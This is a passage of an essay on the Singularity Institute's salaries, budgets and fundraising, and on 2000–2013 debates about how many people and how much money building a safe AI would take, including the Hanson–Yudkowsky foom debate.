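He made a similar complaint about volunteering. In the charity tradition he described, rich people give money, middle-class people give time, and paid staff never get full moral credit for their work. He joked about people who make their living as tobacco executives and get their good conscience from working as clerks in the "Hungry Cat Drive". He thought creating a Singularity was as valid a job as running a factory, and that people could reasonably expect to be paid for it.

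Yudkowsky supported this with a rough theory of the economy. If 100 million people once had to work to support 100 million, and better technology now lets 90 million do it, 10 million people are left over. They can raise everyone's standard of living, lose their jobs, take up some common quest for humanity or produce paperwork. Yudkowsky thought the American economy mostly chose paperwork, and he would have preferred higher living standards and the quest. At most, this shows that a rich society could afford to pay people to build an AI. It doesn't give any particular donor a reason to do so, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that humanity had not agreed to fund its quest.

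His practical argument is more useful. Asking volunteers to make difficult sacrifices, he wrote, "burns" their willpower and their commitment to the Singularity in place of money. This could work because the cause mattered so much to many of them, but he wanted to keep it as a last resort. He objected to people doing a full-time job for nothing, unless they had enough money to do what they liked all day. He accepted volunteers who gave only small amounts of time, which is important because the Plan's open-source scheme needed perhaps a thousand volunteers.

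It is also hard to replace a full-time employee with volunteers working in their spare time. If each of the three part-time volunteers Yudkowsky knew of in 2000 had given ten hours a week, together they would have worked fewer hours than one full-time employee, and any of them could have stopped when they got busy.

Sacrifice may also strengthen commitment, because people who give something up for a cause may come to value it more. Some of the institute's supporters hoped for this when they discussed a fundraiser on LessWrong, the forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. The fundraiser ran until 20 January 2011, with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the software executive Edwin Evans matching gifts up to a total of $125,000. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, one supporter gave £10 after half-remembering that a small donation now makes a larger one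 more likely later. Another named two psychological effects that might explain this. Yudkowsky had written about difficult sacrifices, though, and these may exhaust commitment even if small ones like a £10 gift build it.

In the same thread, a donor who posted as Rain made what looked like a much larger sacrifice by giving $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account. Somebody asked what would happen in an emergency, and Rain turned out to have plenty to fall back on: a secure job, health insurance, a credit card with a high limit, substantial savings in stocks and bonds, and relatives who would help.

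The others went on to argue about an imaginary donor called John, who had a steady job and an overdraft but nothing else. One of them gave John a 3% chance of losing his job, valued the gift at 27 units and valued the resulting hardship at minus 300. On those figures, giving everything away was worth 17.19 units (0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300), and keeping the money was worth 0.97. His opponent replied that eviction and a ruined credit record could be far worse than minus 300. Keeping the money becomes the better choice if the hardship is worse than about minus 840, or about 31 times as bad as the gift is good, and the two men disagreed about whether it would be that bad.

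The opponent also made the better suggestion that John build up an emergency fund before giving. He would donate about as much over his lifetime, with less risk of a disaster that stopped him giving altogether. But he would miss the deadline for the matching offer. The Plan also had a deadline, so keeping slack there meant giving something up too.

### What the institute paid

By 2011 the institute had paid staff. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute and recorded roughly what its people earned.

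| Person | Pay |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar, the president | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey, the chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon, a researcher | $36,000 a year |
| Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Other visiting fellows | Room and board |

The notes are inconsistent about the last row, since they also list $1,500 a month for all the fellows. The four salaries add up to $226,000, out of total spending of about $500,000.

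Yudkowsky's pay was two and a half times the $32,000 he had needed in 2002, or roughly double after inflation. De Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray were living much as he had then, on a small stipend with free housing. In the Plan's terms, the institute had put some of its people on a solid footing but was still running others on a shoestring.

The Plan had called for publishing every staff member's salary, and Yudkowsky couldn't think of a good reason not to. Outsiders could find some of the figures in the institute's tax filings anyway. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a LessWrong post reviewing those filings, listed the officers' pay, and the post's history shows a correction to the figure for Yudkowsky on the day it went up. The revised version, *SIAI* (2011), opens with a statement that its writer had no connection with the institute and had never given it money.

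Murray and his colleagues told Karnofsky that they liked to have a slight surplus for conferences that came up and for "great people that we might run into and want to hire". The Plan's argument for slack is similar, but it concerns emergencies rather than opportunities.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser recalled that he began as an intern and spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone in the organisation to write its first strategic plan. The institute hired him as a researcher in September 2011 and made him executive director soon afterwards. Yudkowsky later said that the institute had enough funding to risk paying Muehlhauser to stay on, well before anybody knew he would run it. The surplus can't have been very large, though, because that summer Yudkowsky was asking LessWrong's readers to help pay for a full-time job for Muehlhauser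 and to write Muehlhauser's name on their donations.

### The argument over Muehlhauser's salary

In 2012, during a long LessWrong discussion of how well the institute was run, several people asked whether it paid its staff too much. Muehlhauser earned $48,000. He believed everyone except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000, which he considered low for the San Francisco Bay Area. One sceptic worked out that $48,000 was about $3,000 a month after tax and wasn't sure this was so low.

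Muehlhauser argued that lower salaries would save money but get less done. He worked about 60 hours a week, so his $48,000 salary came to $15.38 an hour, and he thought the institute could buy hardly anything more efficiently than "Luke-hours". The institute didn't pay much less for simpler work. *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote editors* listed a starting rate of $14 an hour.

But Muehlhauser's hourly rate was low because his hours were long. Over a 40-hour week, the same salary comes to $23.08 an hour. He worked 20 hours a week more than that, which is extra effort that planners following the Plan were not supposed to count on. If 80 hours a week is the most anyone can work, he was working at 75% of the maximum. In the invented example above, where problems take 10 points on average, a team working at 75% has a 64% chance of at least one bad month in a year.

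Muehlhauser gave the example of a trip to the eye doctor. If the institute paid him less, he wrote, he couldn't afford a taxi and would have to spend an hour and a half each way changing buses. He would lose that time for work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or similarly permanent disasters. If the taxi took half an hour each way, it would save him two hours, worth about $31 at his rate of pay. If the round-trip fare was more than that, the taxi made sense only if an hour of his work was worth more to the institute than it paid him. He thought it was, and he may well have been right.

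Even so, the example supports paying for taxis more than it supports paying higher salaries. A $60 round trip every week would cost $3,120 a year, while Muehlhauser earned $12,000 more than the $36,000 most staff had been getting when he arrived. His better argument, in the same discussion, was that staff on very low pay spend a lot of time and energy on saving money in general. He mentioned that he had less than $6,000 in the bank. When an employee has so little saved, a large dental bill can become the employer's problem too.

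A commenter, Steven, objected that Muehlhauser was treating the conclusion as obvious. He thought salaries had once been about 40% of their current level. If so, he argued, the institute could return to the old rates and hire two and a half times as many people, which would also greatly increase how much it got done, although the additional people would be less good. Muehlhauser doubted that pay had ever been so low. When told that Salamon and Rayhawk had at some point lived in Silicon Valley on about $20,000 a year each, he answered that they had probably been using up savings or had found cheap housing.

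Another commenter, Will, thought Muehlhauser had restated his conclusion instead of answering the objection. Will thought $40,000 to $50,000 was quite possibly the right salary, but he wanted reasons, and he said people should be especially careful about sounding certain when their own pay is at stake. Muehlhauser then added that he couldn't really live on less and would leave if the institute cut his salary.

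Others again called for personal sacrifice. One told Muehlhauser that if he really cared about the future, he would work on the problem for less pay. Someone replied sarcastically that the institute evidently needed an emotionless robot with no interest in its own standard of living. Some people also suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper. Its defenders said that donors, collaborators and the technology industry were all in the Bay Area, and that the cost of constant travel would use up the savings.

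A commenter who lived in London supported the salaries but thought Muehlhauser was defending them badly. He argued that taxis and productivity couldn't justify any of the money Muehlhauser spent on having a life outside work. In his view, no one is a perfect altruist, and people will accept a somewhat lower salary for a job that does good, but not a vastly lower one, so the institute had to pay what they would accept. He included himself, since he supported the institute's goals but couldn't have brought himself to take the pay cut.

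This is close to what Yudkowsky had written about volunteers in 2000, without the theory of the economy. It also explains why some experienced programmers reacted badly to a job offer of about $3,000 a month elsewhere in the same circle. A critic said that unexplained low pay looked like an attempt to exploit a young person's enthusiasm. The reply was that the group needed help at once, had no budget, and knew from the institute's experience that some skilled people would work for that money. The Plan had allowed for this kind of hiring only as a last resort.

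### One good worker or several cheaper ones

Steven's objection was about numbers, and it is possible to work out what the numbers would have to be. Let *w* be the salary of a better-paid worker and *v* the salary of a cheaper one. Let *h* be what each employee costs on top of salary, including insurance, equipment and a manager's time, and assume that *h* is the same for both. The money that employs one better-paid worker will then employ (*w* + *h*) ÷ (*v* + *h*) cheaper ones. If each cheaper worker does a fraction *r* of what the better-paid one does, the cheaper team gets more done when

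*r* > (*v* + *h*) ÷ (*w* + *h*).

The table applies this to a salary of $48,000, with the two lower salaries that came up in the argument. It sets overheads at either zero or another $48,000, since one commenter had heard that an employee costs two to three times their salary.

| Cheaper salary | Overheads per person | Cheaper workers for the same money | How productive each must be |
|---|---|---|---|
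| $36,000 | None | 1.33 | More than 75% |
| $36,000 | $48,000 | 1.14 | More than 88% |
| $20,000 | None | 2.4 | More than 42% |
| $20,000 | $48,000 | 1.41 | More than 71% |

The disagreement about what the institute used to pay therefore mattered, because it changed how good the cheaper workers had to be. If the realistic alternative was $36,000, they had to be nearly as good as Muehlhauser, but if it was $20,000 and the overheads were small, they could be less than half as good. Overheads favour having fewer people unless they shrink in proportion to the salary. If every employee costs twice their salary, for example, the overheads make no difference.

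The answer also depends on the job. Two or three competent editors can probably polish more articles than one brilliant editor, and the institute hired editors by the hour. Research is different if it depends on an idea most people would never have. When *r* is close to zero, no number of cheaper workers is enough, and Yudkowsky had always said that building a mind would take genius. An executive director is somewhere in between, and the job is hard to divide.

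The formula applies only if the cheaper workers exist, which the London commenter doubted. Someone 71% as productive as Muehlhauser and willing to live in the Bay Area on $20,000 a year would have been a bargain, but most people that good had better offers. Such people occasionally turned up, apparently including Salamon and Rayhawk, but an institute that wanted to grow couldn't count on finding more of them, or on their staying once their savings ran out.

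Cutting a current employee's pay is a different gamble. If Muehlhauser's work was worth $80,000 a year to the institute (an invented figure), the institute gained $32,000 a year by employing him at his existing salary of $48,000. Cutting his salary to $36,000 would save $12,000 a year if he stayed, but lose the $32,000 gain if he left and nobody could replace him. The cut would be worth making only if the chance of his leaving was below about 27%, and he had just told everyone that he would leave.

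## How many people and how much money the task was thought to need

Between 2000 and 2013, estimates in and around the early AI-safety community of how many people it would take to build a safe AI ranged from one gifted programmer to an entire industry. Steven and Muehlhauser, who were arguing about how the institute should divide a small budget, did not give an estimate.

### From an industry to a private team

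The first and largest estimate was in the Plan, where Yudkowsky said he thought a mind would take a tremendous amount of original programming. He explained that the founders of AI had planned small projects for feeble computers, so they had adopted theories of intelligence that promised success on that scale. He modeled the open-source scheme, and the industry he expected around it, on the World Wide Web, where small teams had written the core protocols and everybody else had supplied the content.

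He had two reasons to expect outsiders to help. First, a brilliant idea in an open project might attract programmers to build it, instead of adding to the staff's work as it would in a closed one. Second, companies would have a financial motive, because early versions of the AI would help them write and debug ordinary software. He put information technology at half of all US capital spending, so even a modest saving would be worth a great deal.

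Yudkowsky also quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose recipe for success was "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". More than 100,000 people worked on the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so 0.3 of it alone would mean over 30,000 people. Yudkowsky thought earlier researchers might already have done part of the work. He hoped that 0.3 Manhattan projects and "1.0 Drexlers" would now be enough, and he aspired to fill the Drexler role himself.

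It's a joke, but it mixes things money can buy with things it can't. A rich enough donor could pay for three-tenths of a Manhattan Project but couldn't buy a scientist of Faraday's ability. Yudkowsky saw a similar difference between his own projects. He thought the Flare programming language was conventional enough to hand to somebody else, while Aicore, the AI architecture, needed someone of exceptional ability, which at the time meant him. Extra money would therefore have sped up Flare much more reliably than Aicore, although Aicore didn't need Flare until its second version.

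Yudkowsky lowered the estimate after the institute's founding in July 2000, when he turned to a private team. The Plan's timeline had fourteen steps, from the first version of Flare to a superhuman mind, and his note at the head of the document reduced them to three stages. He credited the change to the second version of his design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but wrote only that the work "may" take fewer resources. He based the new estimate on a design he liked better and had no working seed AI to support it.

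If the new design was right, the institute no longer needed to create an industry, which weakened the case for a very large budget. But Yudkowsky had also given up the free labour of volunteers and companies. As an invented example, suppose the original scheme needed 1,000 programmer-years and they would have supplied 95% of them, leaving the institute to pay for 50. A private team has to pay for all the work, so the new design would have to cut the total by 95% just to keep the bill the same. If it cut the total by 99%, the institute would pay for 10 programmer-years instead of 50.

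The note gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell whether the estimated cost rose or fell. It also didn't mention supercomputer time, which Yudkowsky had expected to be the largest expense.

### One mad genius or fifty specialists

By 2005 some people on the lists doubted that a large team would help. Michael Wilson, who had worked as a commercial software engineer, had tried working with others to design an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. He said collaborative design didn't work for anything complicated. In his view, an AGI was hard to understand, harder to explain, and didn't divide into parts that people could build separately. He wouldn't have been surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with some implementers following instructions.

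Whether the work can be divided matters because the number of pairs of people grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for fifty. If everybody has to understand everybody else's work, and each pair needs an hour a week to keep up, each person spends four hours a week in conversation on the small team and 49 on the large one, which leaves no time to write. If people can work on separate parts and need only know how the parts connect, most of those conversations are unnecessary.

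Justin Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, quoted Wilson on the SL4 list and disagreed with him. Corwin couldn't think of anyone who had produced both an innovative theory and the finished design of some complicated part of the modern world. His main example was Google, whose two founders had a simple idea as graduate students, but other people designed the file system, the computer clusters and the software that let Google answer queries quickly. These systems shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin also thought a person working alone was too likely to make conceptual mistakes, get stuck or avoid boring problems.

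Wilson had said that an AGI does not divide well into parts. A search engine divides fairly well, so Google is an awkward example to use against him. Corwin's point about mistakes is stronger. A sole designer with a bad idea may work on it for years before anyone else understands it well enough to object.

Corwin didn't want a department the size of one at Microsoft, but he left open how many people the work would need. Stephen Reed was more specific in *Development models* (2005). He worked at Cycorp, which had employed about fifty people since he joined in 1999. Its project, Cyc, had begun in the mid-1980s and aimed to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules for them. Reed listed ten specialties, including linguists, philosophers, programmers who worked on logical inference, and people who could write winning grant proposals. He had once hoped that one motivated person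 could assemble an AGI from published research and free software. After six years at Cycorp, he believed it would take a large integrated team, because any one of the specialties could "entrap the sole inventor".

Fifty people working for six years is 300 person-years, and Cyc was still far from a human mind. So Reed's list is good evidence of what Cyc needed, but weaker evidence of what a project with a different design would need. Because the company was funded by sponsored research, it also needed managers who understood the sponsors and people to write proposals.

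### Goertzel's $25 million

Ben Goertzel gave a much more detailed estimate in 2010. He had been refining one AI design since about 1996 and was building it as OpenCog, an open-source project that the Singularity Institute had helped to start. People often asked him whether fast progress would take a new Manhattan Project, and he thought it would take 33 people.

Ten of them would be AI programmers. Another five would make the software run efficiently across many machines, five would work on robots, and five would build a virtual world for the AI. He added a system administrator, two testers, a project manager, someone to handle the documentation, and a business manager. He and his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin would run the project.

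The staff would cost about $4.3 million a year, at an average of $130,000 each including overheads. Hardware and an office brought this to $5 million, or $25 million over five years. Goertzel thought the project would cost $35 million in Silicon Valley, and as little as $10 million if he based it abroad and hired more local people. Like the Plan, he allowed for salaries close to the market rate, because he wanted experienced programmers, many of whom had families and mortgages.

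The money would buy an AI "toddler", which people would then have to teach and develop further. He expected this to take about five years but allowed for three to eight. At $5 million a year, eight years would cost $40 million.

Goertzel knew more than most people about what such a team costs, because his company Webmind had a research team of 45 people between 1998 and 2001. If the team stayed that size for three years, it used 135 person-years, not many fewer than the 165 in his new budget. He said Webmind had taught him a lot, including what not to do. By 2010 he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of the later design, but he admitted that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of what a brain can do. His figure is therefore a good estimate of the cost of employing 33 people for five years, but a much less certain estimate of the cost of building a toddler-level AI.

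Only about $700,000 a year, a seventh of the budget, would have gone to hardware and the office. Goertzel believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that he mainly lacked programmers.

### A small team against the world economy

The estimates so far were of the cost of building the AI, but Robin Hanson asked what a small team could do with it afterwards. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

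Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for millions of dollars. It has found a set of tools it can use to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The possible profits are so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the company had such a chance.

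The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand astonished professionals. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

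Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how directly a project's output improves whatever produces it. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would also improve the designer. He expected such a system to make little progress below some threshold and extremely rapid progress above it.

Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that two things that speed each other up appear to grow without limit only if you leave out everything that slows them down. Usually dozens of factors are changing together, including several such loops, and the result is still exponential growth, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. He also estimated that, in a world of roughly ten billion people, the small team would need a system about ten billion times as capable as one person to take over.

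That is about 33 doublings. A system that starts at the level of one person and doubles every week gets there in under eight months, while one that doubles every year takes 33 years, even if the rest of the world stands still. If the team had ten times as much money and, on a generous assumption, its system started out ten times as capable, it would save 3.3 doublings, or about three weeks in the fast case and more than three years in the slow one.

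If Yudkowsky was right, a larger budget makes very little difference once a system's rapid growth begins. The money matters earlier, in getting the system to that point. If Hanson was right, the extra money saves years, but the team still has no realistic chance of overtaking everybody else and would do better to contribute its insights to the wider field.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a mind consists of. In their collected posts, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. A small group can have deep insights. He dismissed the Cyc project because he thought it confused knowing many things with being able to learn them. Hanson thought accumulated content might matter much more, and accumulating content takes many people. Yudkowsky pointed to obvious flaws in human thinking as evidence that a machine could easily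 do better. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario. Hanson thought it unlikely, but said that somebody should be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. So he disputed the probability Yudkowsky gave the scenario, but did not oppose paying a few people to prepare for it.

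### Extra years and extra researchers

In the 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that science gains much more from additional time than from additional scientists. Adding a decade seemed to him far more valuable than "adding warm bodies".

His explanation was "serial causal depth", meaning that some discoveries have to come after others. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity and told them about it. He pointed out that Intel, the chip manufacturer, could have hired twice as many researchers, at some expense, to produce new chips twice as fast, but had not. He concluded that Intel expected its best future ideas to depend on discoveries it hadn't made yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

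Yudkowsky took another example from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussion forum and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

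For science as a whole, he relied on an impression that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had many more scientists. He admitted that he had only a distant grasp of most of the fields. Problems might simply have become harder. He also suggested a "hero theory", in which any organisation has room for one to five people who feel allowed to be important. He worried that by filling the position of "Friendly AI guy" he was discouraging others who might have done the work.

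This view is surprising because the same writer's Plan called for a large budget in 2000. He expected a nanotechnological war and thought money would bring the AI sooner. If extra researchers hardly speed up the work, most of that money would have been wasted. The 2013 argument favors starting early and paying a few people for a long time. Ten million dollars will support a team costing $500,000 a year for twenty years or one costing $5 million a year for two, and the smaller team has ten times as long to build on its discoveries.

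Yudkowsky wasn't worried about the cost of computers. Multiplying seven billion people by the number of neurons per brain, connections per neuron and firings per second gives about 10^26 operations a second for the human species. But most people aren't scientists, scientists spend much of their time on other things, and they have to explain their ideas to one another in words. He suspected that a "moderately well-funded project" could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applied to the relevant problems, but he didn't say how much money that would take.

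*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post from later that year, accepts that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time. But its writer doubts that the returns are as poor as Yudkowsky thought, and can't see why a small institute should expect to beat Google or the Department of Defense. The post argues that people tend to give lone geniuses too much credit. For example, some believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, when he supplied an early piece of the theory and other scientists had to do much more before the Manhattan Project could begin.

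The post also points out that scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes and that single-author papers have almost disappeared. This shows that large groups now do much of the important work, but not that they would do it faster if they were larger still. A field whose problems keep getting harder could need bigger teams every decade and still gain little from adding one more person.

Muehlhauser, by then running the renamed institute, largely agreed with *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. In the comments, he wrote that he suspected the easiest way to build an AGI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem". He called the result "Kludge AI" and compared the method to evolution, which had produced human intelligence without philosophical insight. He thought a government or large company might succeed this way with the researchers and computers available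 in 35 years, and that the result would probably not be friendly.

He thought the institute's best hope of getting there first was to attract an unusually large share of people who were brilliant at both mathematics and philosophy, since Google and the intelligence agencies weren't looking for them. But he doubted that it would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted it to publish research that others could use, which is a much smaller and cheaper job.

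### What the money is waiting for

Much of this disagreement is about what limits progress. A project may need a new idea, more people, or more computing power, and money helps differently in each case. Some invented numbers illustrate the differences.

Suppose the project needs one key insight, and each able researcher has an independent 2% chance of finding it in a given year. With *n* such researchers, the chance that at least one finds it that year is 1 − 0.98^*n*. If only twenty people in the world are able enough, the chance stops rising once the project has hired them all.

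Suppose everybody knows what to build and the work takes 300 person-years. Six of those person-years must be done one step after another, and any number of people can share the other 294. With *n* people, the project takes 6 + 294/*n* years.

Suppose the program is ready but needs a computer that costs $1 billion today, and the price halves every eighteen months. A project with a smaller hardware budget, *B*, has to wait 1.5 × log₂($1 billion/*B*) years to buy one.

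| Staff and hardware budget | Chance of the idea in a year, with plenty of able people | The same, with only twenty able people | Time to finish the labour | Wait for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, $10 million | 18% | 18% | 35 years | 10 years |
| 100 people, $100 million | 87% | 33% | 9 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 people, $1 billion | Nearly 100% | 33% | 6.3 years | None |

If the project can't progress without a new idea, a funder should spend money on finding able people and letting them try different things. The formula assumes that their attempts are independent. A hundred people working on one founder's design may be little more likely to succeed than the founder alone, so funding ten small groups would probably be better than funding one large one. If able people are very rare, the funder may soon run out of people worth hiring.

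If labour is the constraint, going from ten people to a hundred saves 26 years, but going from a hundred to a thousand saves less than three. The result depends heavily on how much of the work has to be done in sequence. If that part takes 30 years instead of six, a hundred people need almost 33 years and a thousand need just over 30. Yudkowsky and the lone-genius post in effect disagreed about how long that part would take.

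Hardware is the best argument for a very large budget. More programmers can't shorten the wait for affordable hardware unless they find a way to use a smaller computer. On these figures, each tenfold increase in the hardware budget saves five years, so gaining the ten years the Plan hoped for would take a hundredfold increase. A funder without that much money can wait for prices to fall, but the Plan's deadline would have made waiting dangerous.

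A real project may run into all of these problems at different times. One that still lacks its main idea shouldn't buy the computer yet, since the computer will be cheaper by the time someone has the idea. Linux shows how ideas and labour can go together. Linus Torvalds started it as a student but personally wrote only about 2% of its central program. Thousands of others did most of the work, so both Wilson and Corwin could cite Linux in support of their views.

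### The cost of frontier AI and of making it safe

Yudkowsky mentioned that you can tell whether people or equipment are holding a field back by checking whether the equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night, so their researchers' thinking must be the main limit on progress. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope because there are too few of them. By this test, hardware now limits AI development at least partly, since the leading companies keep their expensive chips busy day and night.

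These companies employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing. The cost of training a single model usually leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the earlier models the staff learned from. Goertzel's $5 million a year now looks far too low for work at the frontier, and his allowance for hardware even more so. The Plan's highest budget, at a billion dollars or more, was much closer. But Yudkowsky arrived at that figure by imagining a seed AI that would rewrite itself on a rented supercomputer. The companies reached that level of spending by training general learning systems on enormous amounts of data, which is nearer to Muehlhauser's Kludge AI.

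Their spending shows what this route costs. It can't rule out a cheaper one that nobody has found.

It also doesn't establish the cost of alignment research, which tries to get an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. Some of this research is similar to mathematics, and its main expense is people. Thirty theorists at a hypothetical $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year. Experiments on the most capable models can cost much more. But using a trained model is far cheaper than training one, so outside researchers may be able to do useful work on a modest budget if a developer gives them access.

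In 2013 Muehlhauser didn't know how far researchers could divide this work among themselves, or whether they could make an existing AI safe without rebuilding it from the start. He expected to find out mostly by trying. If alignment consists mainly of separate experiments, a funder can still achieve a lot with a large sum when advanced AI is close. If it depends on a long series of discoveries, each building on the last, the same money would do more good spread over the preceding twenty years.

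## Whether a small institute could use more money well

A donor who believed that AI safety deserved millions of dollars still had to decide whether the Singularity Institute could spend them well. In February 2011, Karnofsky asked on GiveWell's behalf whether substantially more funding would let the institute expand. Jasen Murray and his colleagues said they had no immediate plans to expand, though they were thinking about better living and working quarters. Michael Vassar also wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, possibly as a project separate from the institute. A project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once the institute had the right groundwork and team.

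### Income and spending to 2012

US charities file public tax returns every year. ProPublica's database of these returns lists the institute's totals from 2010 onwards on the page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. For 2009, Amy Willey emailed Karnofsky the income, and he later published the budget. The figures for earlier years are limits inferred from the forms, balances and gifts described in *SIAI*. From 2002 to 2004, for example, the institute filed a short form then open only to charities with receipts under $100,000.

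| Year | Income | Spending | Nearest level in the Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Under $100,000 a year | Less than income | Between the skeleton institute ($1,000–12,000) and one or two projects |
| 2005 | At least $133,000 | At least $70,000 | One or two projects ($100,000 to $1 million) |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | At least $102,000 | One or two projects |
| 2009 | $631,794 | $541,080 | One or two projects |
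| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | One or two projects |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | One or two projects |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | Just above one or two projects |

The institute had reached the Plan's second level by 2005 and was still there in 2011. Even the $1.3 million it spent in 2012 was slightly less than $1 million in the dollars of 2000, when Yudkowsky published the Plan. Through 2012, it never came close to the next level, about $10 million.

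These totals make the institute look richer than it was. In 2011 almost 30% of its income came from its programmes, mainly the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that cost roughly as much to run as it brought in. In 2012 a fifth of its income came from selling assets. The assets may have included the Summit, which the institute sold to Singularity University after that year's event, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Without the sales, the institute would have spent about $12,000 more than it took in.

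Gifts are a better guide to what supporters would pay for. They came to $756,002 in 2010, $664,211 in 2011 and $1,006,055 in 2012. A few people gave a large part of this money. The most important was Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. He gave $125,000 in 2007 and about $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, which was roughly a third of all gifts in 2010.

The institute also had little in reserve. It ended 2009 with about $170,000, less than four months' spending, and 2011 with enough for just over five months. *SIAI* advised it to save a full year's costs. Extra money could therefore have done some good even if the staff had no new projects in mind, by protecting existing ones against the loss of a donor like Thiel.

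### What the money produced

In the Plan, an institute of this size would have employed two programmers, one writing Flare and the other Aicore. The real institute gave up on that work and mostly ran conferences, trained people and published.

The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in 2006 and didn't charge for admission until 2008. By 2010 the conference was making a small profit, so it reached a large audience at almost no cost to donors. In 2009 the institute launched its visiting fellows programme, and Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, a series of essays on rationality of more than a million words. Over the next year and a half, according to *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the institute published seven research papers and helped the philosopher David Chalmers write an article on the Singularity that led to wide academic discussion.

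That appeal for donations also described a rationality minicamp as "wildly successful." One reader asked, "If it actually were a failure, how would we know?" and objected that the only evidence was the institute's own word and a few participants' reports.

Most of this is hard to price. The institute spent roughly $1.1 million over the eighteen months in which it published the seven papers. That is about $160,000 a paper if the papers were all it produced, but much less if the conferences and LessWrong were worth something too. Karnofsky thought the institute published little for the size of its staff. Muehlhauser answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story seemed to him to have raised more awareness of the danger from AI than a set of clear academic papers normally would. If he was right, some of the institute's best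 results cost little more than one writer's salary.

### The leverage of a small sum

In its 2011 fundraising appeal, the institute quoted Thiel's remark that its people had done a phenomenal job "on a shoestring budget", although Yudkowsky had called it silly eleven years earlier to attempt this work on a shoestring. Thiel thought a donor should always ask how much leverage the money gets, or "Where can a small amount make a big difference?"

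There are good reasons to expect a small budget to achieve more per dollar. An organisation with little money has to choose between projects, and if it chooses well, it funds only the most valuable ones. It also needs fewer managers. Its staff may accept low pay, which in effect means donating part of their salaries and makes their work look cheaper than it is.

These are reasons to expect a high average return, meaning total benefit divided by total spending. A donor considering another gift needs to know the marginal return, the additional benefit per additional dollar, which can be much lower or much higher than the average.

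Suppose an institute produces ten useful papers a year on $500,000, or one for every $50,000, and a university group can produce an equally useful paper for every $125,000 it receives. A donor has a million dollars to give to one of them. How many more papers the institute could produce with that money depends on whether its record comes from one exceptional researcher, whom new colleagues can help only a little, or from a method that anyone competent can learn.

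| Why the institute did well | Extra papers from the million | Cost of each extra paper | Institute's new average cost | Papers if the university gets the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptional researcher | 4 | $250,000 | $107,000 | 8 |
| A method others can learn | 20 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 8 |

The institute's past record is the same in both cases, so the donor can't tell from its frugality which one is true. If the institute depends on one researcher, the donor should give to the university, which would produce twice as many papers with the money. If the donor gave to the institute instead, comparing average costs afterwards wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the institute's papers would still cost less on average than the university's.

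More money could have expanded some of the Singularity Institute's work but not all of it. The Sequences depended on Yudkowsky, and no budget could have hired a second person like him. But by May 2012 Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in progress, with remote researchers doing at least 80% of the hours, and he could have added more researchers fairly easily. He expected the institute to publish more peer-reviewed work that year than in all its earlier years combined, though the dozen papers were still unfinished.

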